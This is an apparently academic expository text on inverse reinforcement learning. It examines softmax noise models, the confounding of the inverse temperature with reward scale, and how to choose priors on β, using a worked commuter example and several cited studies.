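Under an information cost, the second path in this example is instead worth exactly 0.9, because choosing at random among ten equal actions has no information cost if random choice is the default. Bui and colleagues prove that, when every state has the same set of actions, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a limit on the expected KL divergence from a uniform policy, so the two lead to the same soft values. The equivalence does not hold here because some states have one action and others have ten.

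*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses another version, in which the agent foresees her later mistakes but places no value on randomness. The table gives the probability of the first path under each version, with the value of the second path in brackets. In the last column, one of the ten later actions is worth 0.9 and the other nine are worth nothing.

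| How the agent values the later choice | Ten actions worth 0.9 | One worth 0.9, nine worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| She will choose perfectly (Q*) | 0.525 (0.90) | 0.525 (0.90) |
| She will make softmax mistakes | 0.525 (0.90) | 0.691 (0.19) |
| She will pay to depart from a uniform default | 0.525 (0.90) | 0.703 (0.14) |
| Her later randomness has value (soft values) | 0.100 (3.20) | 0.192 (2.44) |

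A softmax over Q* therefore describes someone who errs now but plans as if she will never err again. Rawat and Rust note that Bayesian IRL took this form from the start, and that it treats random choice as an error in optimising. A softmax over Q* could describe a commuter well if a navigation app computes the true values and she sometimes misreads the screen, but less often when the difference in value is large. But when choices affect later ones, none of the four derivations leads to a softmax over Q* in general. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf defined their own softmax over Q*, so their objection applies most strongly to the version they used.

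The problem doesn't arise at the commuter's fork because she returns to it whichever route she takes. The soft value of the next morning is therefore the same for both routes, and the gap stays at 1.

In problems with more structure, the choice between soft values and Q* changes the inferred rewards. Suppose an agent facing the ten-action example takes the second path nine times in ten. An observer using soft values infers that the ten actions are worth about 0.9 each, while an observer using Q* infers that the best of them is worth about 3.2.

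Rawat and Rust criticize the Q* version for label bias, meaning that it gives paths with fewer branches a higher probability even when the total rewards are equal. If one route has no branches, another splits into ten, and all eleven final rewards are 1, a softmax over Q* gives the unbranched route a probability of 0.5 and each of the other ten paths 0.05. Whether this is a fault depends on what the branches are. A person may well be drawn to a street because it has ten different restaurants, but it would be strange for her to drive to an office ten times as often because it has ten parking bays outside.

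### Red buses and blue buses

The parking bays are an instance of an objection to Luce's axiom that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In its best-known form, a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. A softmax now gives each of the three options probability one third, so the probability of driving falls from one half to one third. Most people would expect it to stay at one half and the two buses to share the rest.

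Economists call the fixed odds of Luce's axiom the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property explains why splitting the river path in two cut the main road's share. The softmax satisfies it exactly. Cundy and Filan cite Debreu to say that the softmax violates it, but Debreu's point was that sensible choices often violate it.

The source of the problem depends on the derivation. Under random utility, the two buses can't have independent shocks, because whatever puts the traveller off buses today applies to both colours. Under maximum entropy and information costs, the result depends on how the modeller lists the actions, because a uniform distribution over three labels differs from a uniform distribution over two modes of transport. Setting the default probabilities to one half for the car and one quarter for each bus can fix an information-cost model.

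Economists usually handle similar options with a nested logit, which groups them and lets their shocks be correlated. A parameter λ equals 1 when the shocks within a group are independent and approaches 0 as they become identical. If two buses form a group and a third option outside it is equally good, the buses' combined share is 2^λ / (1 + 2^λ). This share is two thirds at λ = 1, 59% at λ = 0.5, and close to one half as λ approaches 0. The modeller must choose the groups in advance.

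This is hard to do for a robot arm or a person walking across a room, because the possible trajectories form a continuum in which every path has close neighbours. Bobu and colleagues built LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", for such cases. It divides the exponential weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

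Here ξ is a trajectory and s measures how similar it is to another trajectory ξ′, using a bell-shaped function of the distance between their features. For the buses, the sum that replaces the integral is 2 for each bus and 1 for the car, so each bus gets a share of one quarter and the car gets one half. Partial similarity gives results in between. The drawback is an extra parameter, the width of the bell, which sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose it automatically by fitting a density to a sample of trajectories.

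They also tested the prediction on people recruited online, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw equally short paths to the left and right of the obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. The softmax predicts that only 23% of this group would go left, while LESS predicts no change from 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left.

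This is decent evidence against the softmax and weaker evidence for LESS. The second group's choices didn't differ significantly from the LESS prediction, but a sample of 37 people was too small to reveal a moderate error. The result also lies between the two predictions, as one would expect if people regard the extra paths as similar but not identical.

Duplicate options don't always need correcting. If a typist's finger sometimes lands on the wrong key, she will make more errors on a keyboard with more wrong keys nearby. The right correction depends on whether the randomness comes from the agent's reasons or from how she carries out the action, and the softmax formula doesn't specify which.

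### The same likelihood in econometrics

Economists have estimated rewards from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using what they call dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to these models when the shocks are Gumbel. Both produce softmax probabilities over soft values, and the entropy bonus in IRL equals the expected value of the unseen shocks in the economists' models. The two fields developed separately, and Rawat and Rust mention a paper that, as recently as 2024, rediscovered the economists' approach by deriving the IRL policy from Gumbel shocks.

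Dynamic discrete choice and IRL explain the randomness in an agent's choices differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent acts optimally on information that the observer lacks, while in IRL the agent's policy is itself random. For the commuter at β = 1, both explanations give every sequence of choices the same probability, so no amount of data from the fork can distinguish them.

Treating the commuter's main-road trips as mistakes and treating them as responses to real shocks lead to opposite advice. Suppose an assistant offers to take her along the river path every morning. If the main-road trips are mistakes, she currently earns an average reward of 0.731 a day, and the assistant raises it to 1. If they are responses to real shocks, she earns 1.313 a day, with 0.731 from the routes and 0.582 (also the entropy of her policy) from acting on the shocks, and the assistant lowers the total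 to 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's finding that inferred rewards can yield a better policy than the demonstrator's depends on reading the demonstrator's deviations as mistakes.

IRL can borrow methods from econometrics. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian estimators that simulate the unseen shocks along with the unknown parameters, so the shocks need not follow a Gumbel distribution or be independent over time. They find relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality. One exception is a 2020 study by Hoiles and colleagues, which modelled YouTube commenters as agents for whom using information takes effort.

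### Using the softmax without believing it

Many modellers would reply that a noise model needn't be literally true. Statisticians use normal errors without believing that anything is exactly normal, and the softmax has similar practical advantages. It makes actions less probable the worse they are, never rules out a reward function because of one mistake, and has only one parameter. Cundy and Filan defend it partly on these grounds, pointing to its use in studies of betting, attention to advertisements and decisions in the brain. Gleave and Toyer similarly concede that the feature-matching argument for maximum-entropy IRL no longer applies when the reward function is non-linear, but say that the method still seems to work well.

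The defence is sound when the question is which of two options the agent prefers. If an agent takes the river path on eight trips out of ten, that is evidence that it prefers the river path under any rule that makes better actions more probable. The defence is much weaker when the answer depends on how strong a preference is, because the noise model converts choice frequencies into preference strengths. In IRL, much of the information about the size of a preference comes from the errors, which in ordinary regression are a nuisance around the quantity of interest.

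Suppose the commuter cares only about travel time, and elsewhere on her journey she avoids a ten-minute detour 99% of the time. At the fork she takes the river path 80% of the time. A softmax model implies that the main road is 3.0 minutes worse, while a model with normal shocks implies 3.6 minutes. If roadworks then add 3.3 minutes to the river path, the softmax model predicts that she will usually take the main road, and the model with normal shocks predicts that she will still usually take the river path.

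## Separating the inverse temperature from the size of the rewards

The softmax model could express the commuter's preference as 3.0 minutes only because her reward was travel time and the ten-minute detour showed how strongly she responds to a minute. Most reward functions have no such unit. Without one, her behaviour determines the product of β and the rewards, but not β or the rewards separately.

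### Why behaviour fixes only the product

Multiply every reward by a positive number k. Multiplying both sides of the Bellman equation by k gives

k × Q*(s, a) = k × R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of k × Q*(s′, a′) ]

The k can move inside the maximum because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which action is best. So k × Q* solves the Bellman equation for the rewards k × R, and with γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. Now divide β by k. The exponents in the softmax become

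(β / k) × (k × Q*(s, a)) = β × Q*(s, a)

and the policy is the same in every state. Rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 2 predict exactly what rewards of 100 and 0 predict with β = 0.02.

Soft action values have the same problem. Their formula contains β, but multiplying the rewards by k and dividing β by k still makes every soft value k times as large, so the exponents again don't change.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games. An observer can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

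The ambiguity arises only because β is unknown. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that for a given β, a softmax over Q* determines the reward function up to two kinds of change, neither of which is multiplication by k. The first, potential shaping, adds γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The second moves reward between possible next states without changing the average for any action, and matters only if rewards depend on the next state.

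A value such as β = 1 can't be interpreted unless the modeller states the scale of the rewards. With rewards in euros, β = 1 describes the same behaviour as β = 0.01 with rewards in cents. The discount factor γ also matters, because β multiplies action values rather than rewards. Suppose a choice between two actions determines whether an agent gets a reward of 1 or 0 in every period from now on. The actions' values differ by 10 if γ is 0.9 and by 100 if γ is 0.99. At β = 0.1, the odds of choosing the better action are 2.7 to 1 when γ is 0.9 and 22,026 to 1 when γ is 0.99.

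### Conventions for the unit of reward

Modellers commonly bound the rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, for example, drew each reward from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in their experiments. But a bound only limits how large the scale can be. The commuter takes the river path 80% of the time if the rewards are 1 and 0 and β = 1.39, and also if the rewards are 0.5 and 0 and β = 2.77. Requiring the largest reward to be exactly 1 and the smallest exactly 0 fixes the scale, but makes it depend on the two most extreme outcomes. If the modeller adds a flooded underpass that is ten times as bad as the main road, the gaps between the other rewards shrink and β has to rise to compensate.

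Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf switched to rewards that sum to one across states, with a Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over sets of proportions). This only partly separates the reward function from the inverse temperature β, although they said it had the advantage of "clearly separating" the two. If each of the commuter's routes is a state, rewards of 1 and 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.6 and 0.4 all sum to one, and all give the river path a probability of 80% when β is 1.39, 2.77 and 6.93 respectively. Mixing a reward function with the uniform one shrinks the differences between rewards without changing their sum, and a larger β compensates. The Dirichlet prior makes some of these reward functions more probable than others, but the constraint alone allows all of them.

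Requiring the rewards to sum to one also makes the unit of reward depend on the number of states. With ten states and all allowed reward functions equally probable, the rewards of two states differ by 0.10 on average under this constraint, and by 0.33 if each reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The same prior on β therefore implies much more reliable agents in the earlier paper than in the later one.

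If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the modeller can instead require the vector of weights to have length one. Virk and colleagues do this, estimating the ratio of the weights to the temperature 1/β by least squares and then using the assumed length to separate the two. They prove that this method identifies both quantities exactly when the features are informative enough to determine the ratio and the players don't choose uniformly at random. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights on the features are still right.

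The drawback of scaling the weights to length one is that β then depends on the units of the features. Suppose a commuter loses 0.6 for each minute of travel and 0.8 for each hill, which gives weights of length one. If the modeller records time in hours, the weight on time becomes 36. Rescaling the weights to length one divides them all by about 36, so β becomes about 36 times as large for the same commuter.

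Normalising a full table of rewards also makes β depend on potential shaping, which changes the table's length but not the behaviour. For example, suppose the commuter has rewards of 1 and 0 at her morning fork and 2 and 0 at her evening fork. Setting Φ to 3 at work and 0 at home changes these to 3.7 and 2.7 in the morning and −1 and −3 in the evening. Her policy stays the same, but the table's length rises from 2.24 to 5.57, so β is 2.5 times as large after normalisation.

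The modeller therefore has to pick one reward function from each such family before normalising, for example by making the rewards in each state average zero. But this removes any difference in reward between states that doesn't depend on the action taken. Rawat and Rust warn of a similar problem with economists' practice of assuming a known reward for one action in each state. If the assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict behaviour in a new environment.

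*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) both centres and normalises the rewards. Its model sorts unlabelled movement tracks by reward function and by temperature, with the same set of temperatures available to every reward function. For 140 tracks from 79 white storks, four reward functions and three temperatures scored best on a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. If two storks share a reward function, the ratio of their temperatures doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but comparing storks with different reward functions is meaningful only to the extent that the normalisation makes their rewards comparable.

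The modeller can also estimate β in a separate task where the rewards are known, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does, and then use that estimate in the task where they are unknown. This assumes that the agent is equally reliable in both tasks and that a unit of reward means the same in both.

Finally, the modeller can set β to 1 and let the rewards take any size. Rawat and Rust do this when they work out which differences in value can be inferred from behaviour. The rewards are then in units of the agent's noise, so a careful commuter appears to want the river path more than a careless commuter with the same preferences.

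### When the prior settles the split

A Bayesian observer might hope to avoid these conventions by putting a proper prior, one whose total probability is one, on both β and the rewards. Bayes' rule then does give a proper posterior for each. However, the likelihood depends only on the product, so once the observer knows the product, the data add nothing about how it splits:

p(β | βΔ, D) = p(β | βΔ)

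Suppose an observer knows that the commuter prefers the river path and puts independent exponential priors of rate 1 on β and on the value gap Δ. Unlimited observation then shows that she takes the river path on exactly 80% of mornings, so βΔ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The central 90% of the posterior for β still runs from 0.44 to 3.2, compared with 0.05 to 3.0 under the prior. A β of 0.05 now falls outside this interval only because it would require a gap of about 28, which the prior on the gap makes extremely improbable.

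Fixing the rewards while keeping the same prior on β causes a more practical problem. Return to the ten choices, eight of A and two of B, under R1, with an exponential prior of rate 1 on β. Write p for the probability of A, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)). The log posterior is

8 log p + 2 log(1 − p) − β + constant

Its slope with respect to β is Δ × (8 − 10p) − 1, and setting this to zero gives

p = 0.8 − 0.1 / Δ

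Under R1 the gap is 1. Multiplying the rewards by 2 or 10 expresses the same preference in smaller units.

| Value gap Δ | Most probable β | β × Δ | Probability of A at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.32 | 0.79 |

She took the river path on 80% of the mornings, and the model's prediction for the next one ranges from 70% to 79% depending on the units of reward. If the gap between the two rewards is one third or less, the most probable β is zero, so the model gives each path a 50% chance. This happens because the prior penalises each unit of β equally, while a smaller β can explain the same choices when the rewards are larger.

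The effect remains when we average over β instead of taking the peak. The predicted probability of A under R1 is then 0.73 at a gap of 1 and 0.80 at a gap of 10. The inferred odds for R1 over R2 also rise, from about 17:1 to about 44:1.

Changing the prior on β whenever the unit changes fixes this. If the rewards double, β should halve, so the exponential prior should have a rate of 2. The formula becomes p = 0.8 − 0.2 / Δ, which again gives 0.70 at a gap of 2. Code that rescales rewards for numerical convenience but leaves the prior on β unchanged alters the model without warning.

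### Records without a mistake

Even a fixed unit of reward doesn't guarantee a finite estimate of β. Suppose some candidate reward function makes every observed action optimal. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the weight of the chosen action gives its probability as

1 / Σ_b exp(−β × gap_b)

where gap_b is how much worse action b is than the chosen one. No gap is negative, so raising β never lowers this probability, and raises it whenever some alternative is strictly worse. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with β and has no finite maximum.

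If the commuter takes the river path on all ten mornings, R1 gives that record a probability of 0.044 at β = 1, 0.935 at β = 5 and 0.9995 at β = 10. A program that maximises the likelihood will raise β until it reaches a search limit or runs out of numerical precision, and the value it reports will reflect that limit. The same failure occurs in logistic regression, where statisticians call it complete separation. Setting β to 1 doesn't help if the rewards are unbounded, because the program will inflate the rewards instead.

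Such records are common. If the modeller can set the reward for each state-action pair freely, some reward function makes every observed action optimal as long as the agent never took two different actions in the same state. The modeller can give a reward of 1 to each observed action and to one action in each unvisited state, and 0 to everything else, so that following these actions earns the maximum reward at every step. A short demonstration in a large environment will often meet this condition, even if the agent was careless. The commuter's eight-and-two record doesn't meet it, because she took both routes from the same fork.

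Large values of β also bring back the ambiguity of strict optimality. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) notes that as β grows without limit, each choice becomes a constraint that requires only that the chosen option be at least as good as the alternatives.

With a flat prior over all positive values of β, the posterior doesn't exist, because the likelihood approaches 1 as β grows and the area under it is infinite. The exponential prior of rate 1 gives a finite most probable β, which implies a main-road trip once in 10 mornings if the reward gap is 1, or once in 100 if the gap is 10. The commuter's record contains no main-road trips, so the nonzero frequency comes from the prior and the unit of reward.

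### What a second environment adds

More varied observations can resolve much of the ambiguity in the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent who follows a softmax over soft action values. They assume that the observer knows her policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and β. Their first theorem says that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value:

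R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[ v(s′) ]

With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces an equivalent result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond finite sets of states and actions.

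At the commuter's single fork, v is one number that shifts both rewards equally, so knowing β determines the gap between them. When actions lead to different places, knowing β is no longer enough. Suppose taking the main road moves her permanently to another office with only one daily route. Let β = 1, γ = 0.5 and the reward for the river path be 0, and suppose she takes the main road half the time. Two accounts fit this behavior perfectly. She may enjoy the drive, with a reward of 0.69 for that trip and 0 for each later one, or she may dislike it, with a reward of −0.31, but want the new office, where each later trip has a reward of 1.

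The two accounts differ for a more patient commuter. With γ = 0.9, she takes the main road 20% of the time under the first account and 60% under the second. The second theorem of Cao and colleagues uses this idea, with two agents who have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Suppose two reward functions fit both agents. By the formula above, the difference between them must equal w(s) − γ × E[w(s′)] for some function w, with the first agent's discount factor and transition probabilities. It must also have the same form with the second agent's, for some function w̃. If the two expressions can agree for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant, the rewards are identified up to an additive constant.

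Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards unless the two problems differ substantially. In the example, an error of one percentage point in each observed frequency can move the inferred reward at the new office by about 0.04 if the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, but by about 3 if they are 0.5 and 0.51.

Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which one environment is enough. In one case, the agent faces a deadline, her rewards don't change over time, and the reward at the end is known. Her policy shifts as the deadline approaches, which gives the observer some of the variation that a second environment would. In another case, the reward depends only on the state, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied destinations.

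None of these results recovers β. Multiplying every reward by k and dividing β by k leaves the policy unchanged under every discount factor and every set of transition probabilities, so adding more environments of this kind cannot determine the scale. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and others on strictly optimal agents, which recovers rewards only up to a shift and a scale. The softmax policy lets Cao and colleagues determine the scale only because they take β as given.

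Changing the rewards by a known amount does determine their scale. Suppose a one-euro toll on the river path cuts the commuter's use of it from 80% to 60%. Her log-odds of taking it fall from 1.39 to 0.41, so β is 0.98 per euro, and the river path was worth 1.41 euros more to her than the main road before the toll.

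## Choosing a prior on the inverse temperature

The toll made it possible to measure β, but most demonstrations don't include one. The modeller then has to estimate in advance how reliable the agent is likely to be, and a record of only ten choices won't do much to correct a bad estimate.

### A single fixed value

Many modellers fix β rather than put a prior on it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier researchers often left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or chose one value by rule of thumb and used it for every kind of human feedback.

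Fixing the inverse temperature removes one unknown. With two mirror-image hypotheses such as R1 and R2, the value chosen affects how confident the observer is but not which hypothesis the observer favors, as the ten choices showed.

A default of β = 1 also implies different error rates in different environments. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses it in two simulated grids. In the first, the goal is worth 100 and the unknown rewards for mud, water and lava lie between −100 and 0. The best action there is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as one worth 50 less. In the second, the rewards come from a normal distribution centred on zero and mostly lie within a few points of it. The best action there is only 7.4 times as likely as one worth 2 less. The fixed value did no harm because the simulated experts had β = 1 and the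 learner knew this. With a human demonstrator, fixing β at 1 would mean assuming near-perfect choices in the first grid and frequent mistakes in the second.

### Turning the prior into choice frequencies

Before using a prior on β, a modeller should convert it into a prior on choice probabilities, because few people have an opinion about β itself, while many have one about how often a commuter takes the route she prefers.

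Take two actions with a value gap of Δ. The agent picks the better one more than 90% of the time when βΔ exceeds ln 9, or in other words when β exceeds ln 9 / Δ. Under Gamma(1,1), the exponential prior of rate 1, the probability that β exceeds x is e^(−x). The chance that the agent is more than 90% reliable is therefore

e^(−ln 9 / Δ) = 9^(−1/Δ)

The same calculation with 1.5 in place of 9 gives the chance that she is more than 60% reliable.

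| Value gap Δ | Right less than 60% of the time | Right 60–90% of the time | Right more than 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 1 | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| 10 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 97.8% |

Under a Gamma(1,1) prior on the inverse temperature, a person choosing between two actions almost certainly chooses nearly at random if the actions' values differ by 0.1, and almost never makes a mistake if they differ by 100. The prior isn't neutral in either case, though its formula is the same.

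The effect of a prior on β also depends on the number of actions. With four moves, three of them equally bad, the agent picks the best move more than 90% of the time only if βΔ exceeds ln 27. When the gap Δ is 1, the probability of this under a Gamma(1,1) prior is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, compared with 11% for two moves.

In a larger environment, the gaps vary between states and between reward functions, so there is no single formula. The modeller can instead draw a few hundred policies from the prior, using the four steps given earlier, and record how often each policy takes the best action in each state. If most of the policies seem unrealistic for a person, the prior needs changing, preferably before any model is fitted.

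### The shape of the prior

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used a Gamma(1,1) prior on β in 2011, as did Choi and Kim in 2015. It has a simple formula, allows every positive value, and keeps the estimate of β finite even when the demonstrations contain no mistakes. But its density is highest at β = 0, where the demonstrator's preferences have no effect on her choices.

A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape and a rate. The rate only sets the scale, so doubling it halves every quantile of β. The shape determines how the density behaves near β = 0. If the shape is above 1, the density falls to zero there, so the prior gives little weight to agents who choose almost at random.

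A log-normal prior, under which ln β has a normal distribution, also has no density at zero, and a modeller can set it from two judgements about behaviour. Suppose the modeller thinks the commuter is equally likely to be above or below 80% reliable, and has a 5% chance of being above 99%. At a gap of 1, these reliabilities correspond to β = 1.39 and β = 4.60. The log-normal with those two percentiles has a median of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.73 on the log scale. It also implies a 5% chance that she is less than 60% reliable, which the modeller didn't specify. If that seems wrong, the modeller needs a prior with a different shape.

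The next table compares four priors for the commuter's fork, with a gap of 1. The last column gives the odds for R1 over R2 after the eight-and-two record. Gamma(2,1) has shape 2 and rate 1.

| Prior on β | Right less than 60% of the time | Median reliability | Right more than 90% of the time | Odds for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1,1) | 33% | 67% | 11% | 17 to 1 |
| Gamma(2,1) | 6% | 84% | 36% | 88 to 1 |
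| Log-normal, as above | 5% | 80% | 26% | 110 to 1 |
| Fixed at 1.39 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 4,096 to 1 |

The odds depend mostly on the low end of the prior. A commuter who prefers the main road could plausibly take the river path eight times in ten only if her preferences barely affected her choices, so nearly all the support for R2 comes from values of β close to zero. This is why Gamma(2,1) gives lower odds than the log-normal despite its higher median. The upper tail has almost no effect here, because two mistakes in ten rule out a very careful commuter. If she had made no mistakes, the upper tail would determine how large the estimate of β could get.

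### Borrowing from earlier people

Psychologists have fitted softmax models to human choices for decades, so a modeller may be able to derive a prior from existing data. Gershman (2016), in *Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models*, proposed this for models of how people learn from rewards. The modeller estimates β for each person in an existing dataset, fits a standard distribution to those estimates, and uses that distribution as the prior for new people.

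Basing the prior on estimates of β from an earlier study is much better than guessing when the two groups are alike, but those estimates depend on that study's unit of reward. It is safer to take how reliably people chose the better option in a comparable decision and recalculate β in the new units.

The two uses of β also differ in which values it multiplies. In models of learning, β multiplies the values a person has estimated so far by trial and error, whereas in IRL it usually multiplies the true optimal values. A person who consistently acts on poor estimates therefore has a high β in the learning model and a low one in IRL.

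A prior fitted to earlier estimates of the inverse temperature will be too wide unless the modeller allows for the error in each one. Estimates from short records are noisy, so they vary more than people's true inverse temperatures do, and someone who made no mistakes has no finite estimate.

### Several demonstrators at once

When several people provide demonstrations, the observer can learn about the population and the individuals together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf set up such a hierarchical model in their 2011 paper on multiple tasks. It works as follows:

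1. Draw the two parameters of a gamma distribution from a prior of their own.
2. For each demonstration, draw a β from that gamma distribution and a reward function from the reward prior.
3. Compute the softmax policy for each pair and the probability that it gives to the corresponding demonstration.
4. Multiply these probabilities together. The product is the evidence for this particular gamma distribution and this set of βs and reward functions.

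Each person has their own β, but one person's choices affect the inference about the others because they change which gamma distributions are plausible. The paper does not specify a prior on the two gamma parameters, so the modeller has to choose one. The check on choice frequencies applies to this prior too.

As a simplified example, suppose that commuters have one of the two earlier levels of care, 90% or 60%, and that the observer considers every share of careful commuters from 0 to 1 equally probable. A single commuter then has an even chance of being careful, as before, and the ten choices favour the river path by 30 to 1. If the observer has already watched nine colleagues for long enough to be sure that all nine are careful, the chance that the tenth is careful rises to 10 in 11, and the same ten choices favour the river path by 194 to 1. If all nine had been careless, the odds would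 be 13 to 1.

This borrowing is justified only if the observer has no particular reason to think the tenth commuter differs from the rest. Rewards must also be in a common unit, or the βs won't be comparable.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the model on randomly generated environments. Each demonstrator had a different reward function and made 50 choices, following a softmax policy with a β between 2 and 8. With 20 tasks and one demonstration for each, their earlier single-task model led to policies that lost less value than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model did clearly better than the single-task model. Its advantage grew as they added tasks, while the single-task model slowly got worse. In another experiment, on a short chain of states, they split ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, and the hierarchical model's lead over a simple imitator increased with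 the number of tasks.

These results support the hierarchical model as a whole but provide little evidence about its treatment of temperature. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attribute the single-task model's decline to its assumption that all the demonstrations share one reward function, which was false here. They report the losses separately for each value of β, so the pooled demonstrators apparently all had the same β. A test of the temperature hierarchy would mix careful and careless demonstrators and compare giving each demonstrator a separate β with using a shared one.

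### Measuring β on known rewards

A modeller who can work with the demonstrator in advance may not have to guess β. Ghosal and colleagues give people a calibration task in which the observer chooses the reward function. β is then the only unknown, and they estimate it as the value that makes the person's answers most probable.

Their main experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares. Each of the four colours had a reward, and the four rewards formed a vector of length one, which fixed the unit of reward. For calibration, a simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions. The observer then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function and computed the posterior over 1,000 candidates. The feedback took one of three forms: a demonstration, a choice between two recorded routes, or a decision about when to stop a moving robot.

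They compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with an oracle given the true value. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that a planner misses by maximising the average inferred reward. When the simulated person was very unreliable, fitting β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the oracle. The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average for every form of feedback.

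Twenty choices at the commuter's fork would give a much rougher estimate. If she took the better route in 16 of them, the estimate would be 1.39, with a rough 95% interval from 0.29 to 2.48, which corresponds to taking the better route between 57% and 92% of the time. In that case it makes more sense to use the whole posterior from the calibration task as the prior for the real one.

The simulated people so far followed the softmax exactly. Ghosal and colleagues then gave them three systematic biases:

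- Myopic people discount the future too heavily.
- Extremal people pay attention mainly to the most intense reward along a route.
- Optimistic people overestimate the probability of good outcomes, and pessimistic people underestimate it.

Each simulated person chose by a softmax with β = 1 over values distorted by their bias, so the default of 1 was in one sense the correct noise level. The fitted β still did better on demonstrations from myopic and extremal people, because a person with distorted values looks less reliable when judged by the true values. When the two biases were combined, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for an oracle that knew the biases.

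Fitting β didn't help with optimism, and even where it helped, it often did much worse than the oracle. For optimistic people, the best β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on the calibration task didn't transfer. For extremely myopic people, it did transfer, and a softmax could imitate their behaviour closely. But many reward functions explained that behaviour about equally well, and no value of β can resolve that ambiguity.

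They also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrating difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person did nothing. Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to optimal anyway. The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001).

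These p-values probably overstate the evidence if they treat the 35 trials as independent, since each person contributed five. The direction of the results is believable, but the size of the benefit depends on how hard the researchers made the interface.

The strong result for choosing questions has a separate explanation. A demonstration lets a person choose among many routes, most of which reveal little about the reward, and an unreliable person will often pick one of those. A comparison can offer only two routes that distinguish the leading hypotheses. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative when β is high and comparisons are more informative when it is low, even if the person is equally reliable at both. An observer who assumes the wrong β therefore chooses less informative questions and also misinterprets the answers.

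The method's main weakness is that it requires people to adopt a reward function on request. This is easy when the reward depends on coloured squares, but a commuter told to pretend she hates the river may be more or less careful than usual.

### Why too high is worse than too low

In the simulations, setting β too high raised regret a lot, while setting it too low hardly did. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate.

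The commuter example shows why. Suppose that most people at her office prefer the river path, so the observer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that she does too. She does prefer it, but she is careless and takes it only 60% of the time. Suppose she takes the main road on six of ten mornings. A commuter like her will take it at least that often about one time in six. An observer who assumes the correct β of 0.41 multiplies the odds for the main road by 2.25 and still favours the river path by 1.8 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 5 multiplies them by about 22,000 and wrongly favours the main road by more than 5,000 to 1.

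Now suppose she is very careful, with β = 5, and takes the river path on all ten mornings. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 0.41 multiplies the odds for the river path by 58. The factor should be much larger, but the observer still identifies the right route.

Ghosal and colleagues support the recommendation with three propositions. The most useful one is that if the person chooses an option worse than the best by an amount Δ, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−βΔ), which falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

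According to another proposition, the observer grows more confident as the assumed β increases, as happened with the ten choices. The proof compares only the two extremes, β = 0 and β growing without limit.

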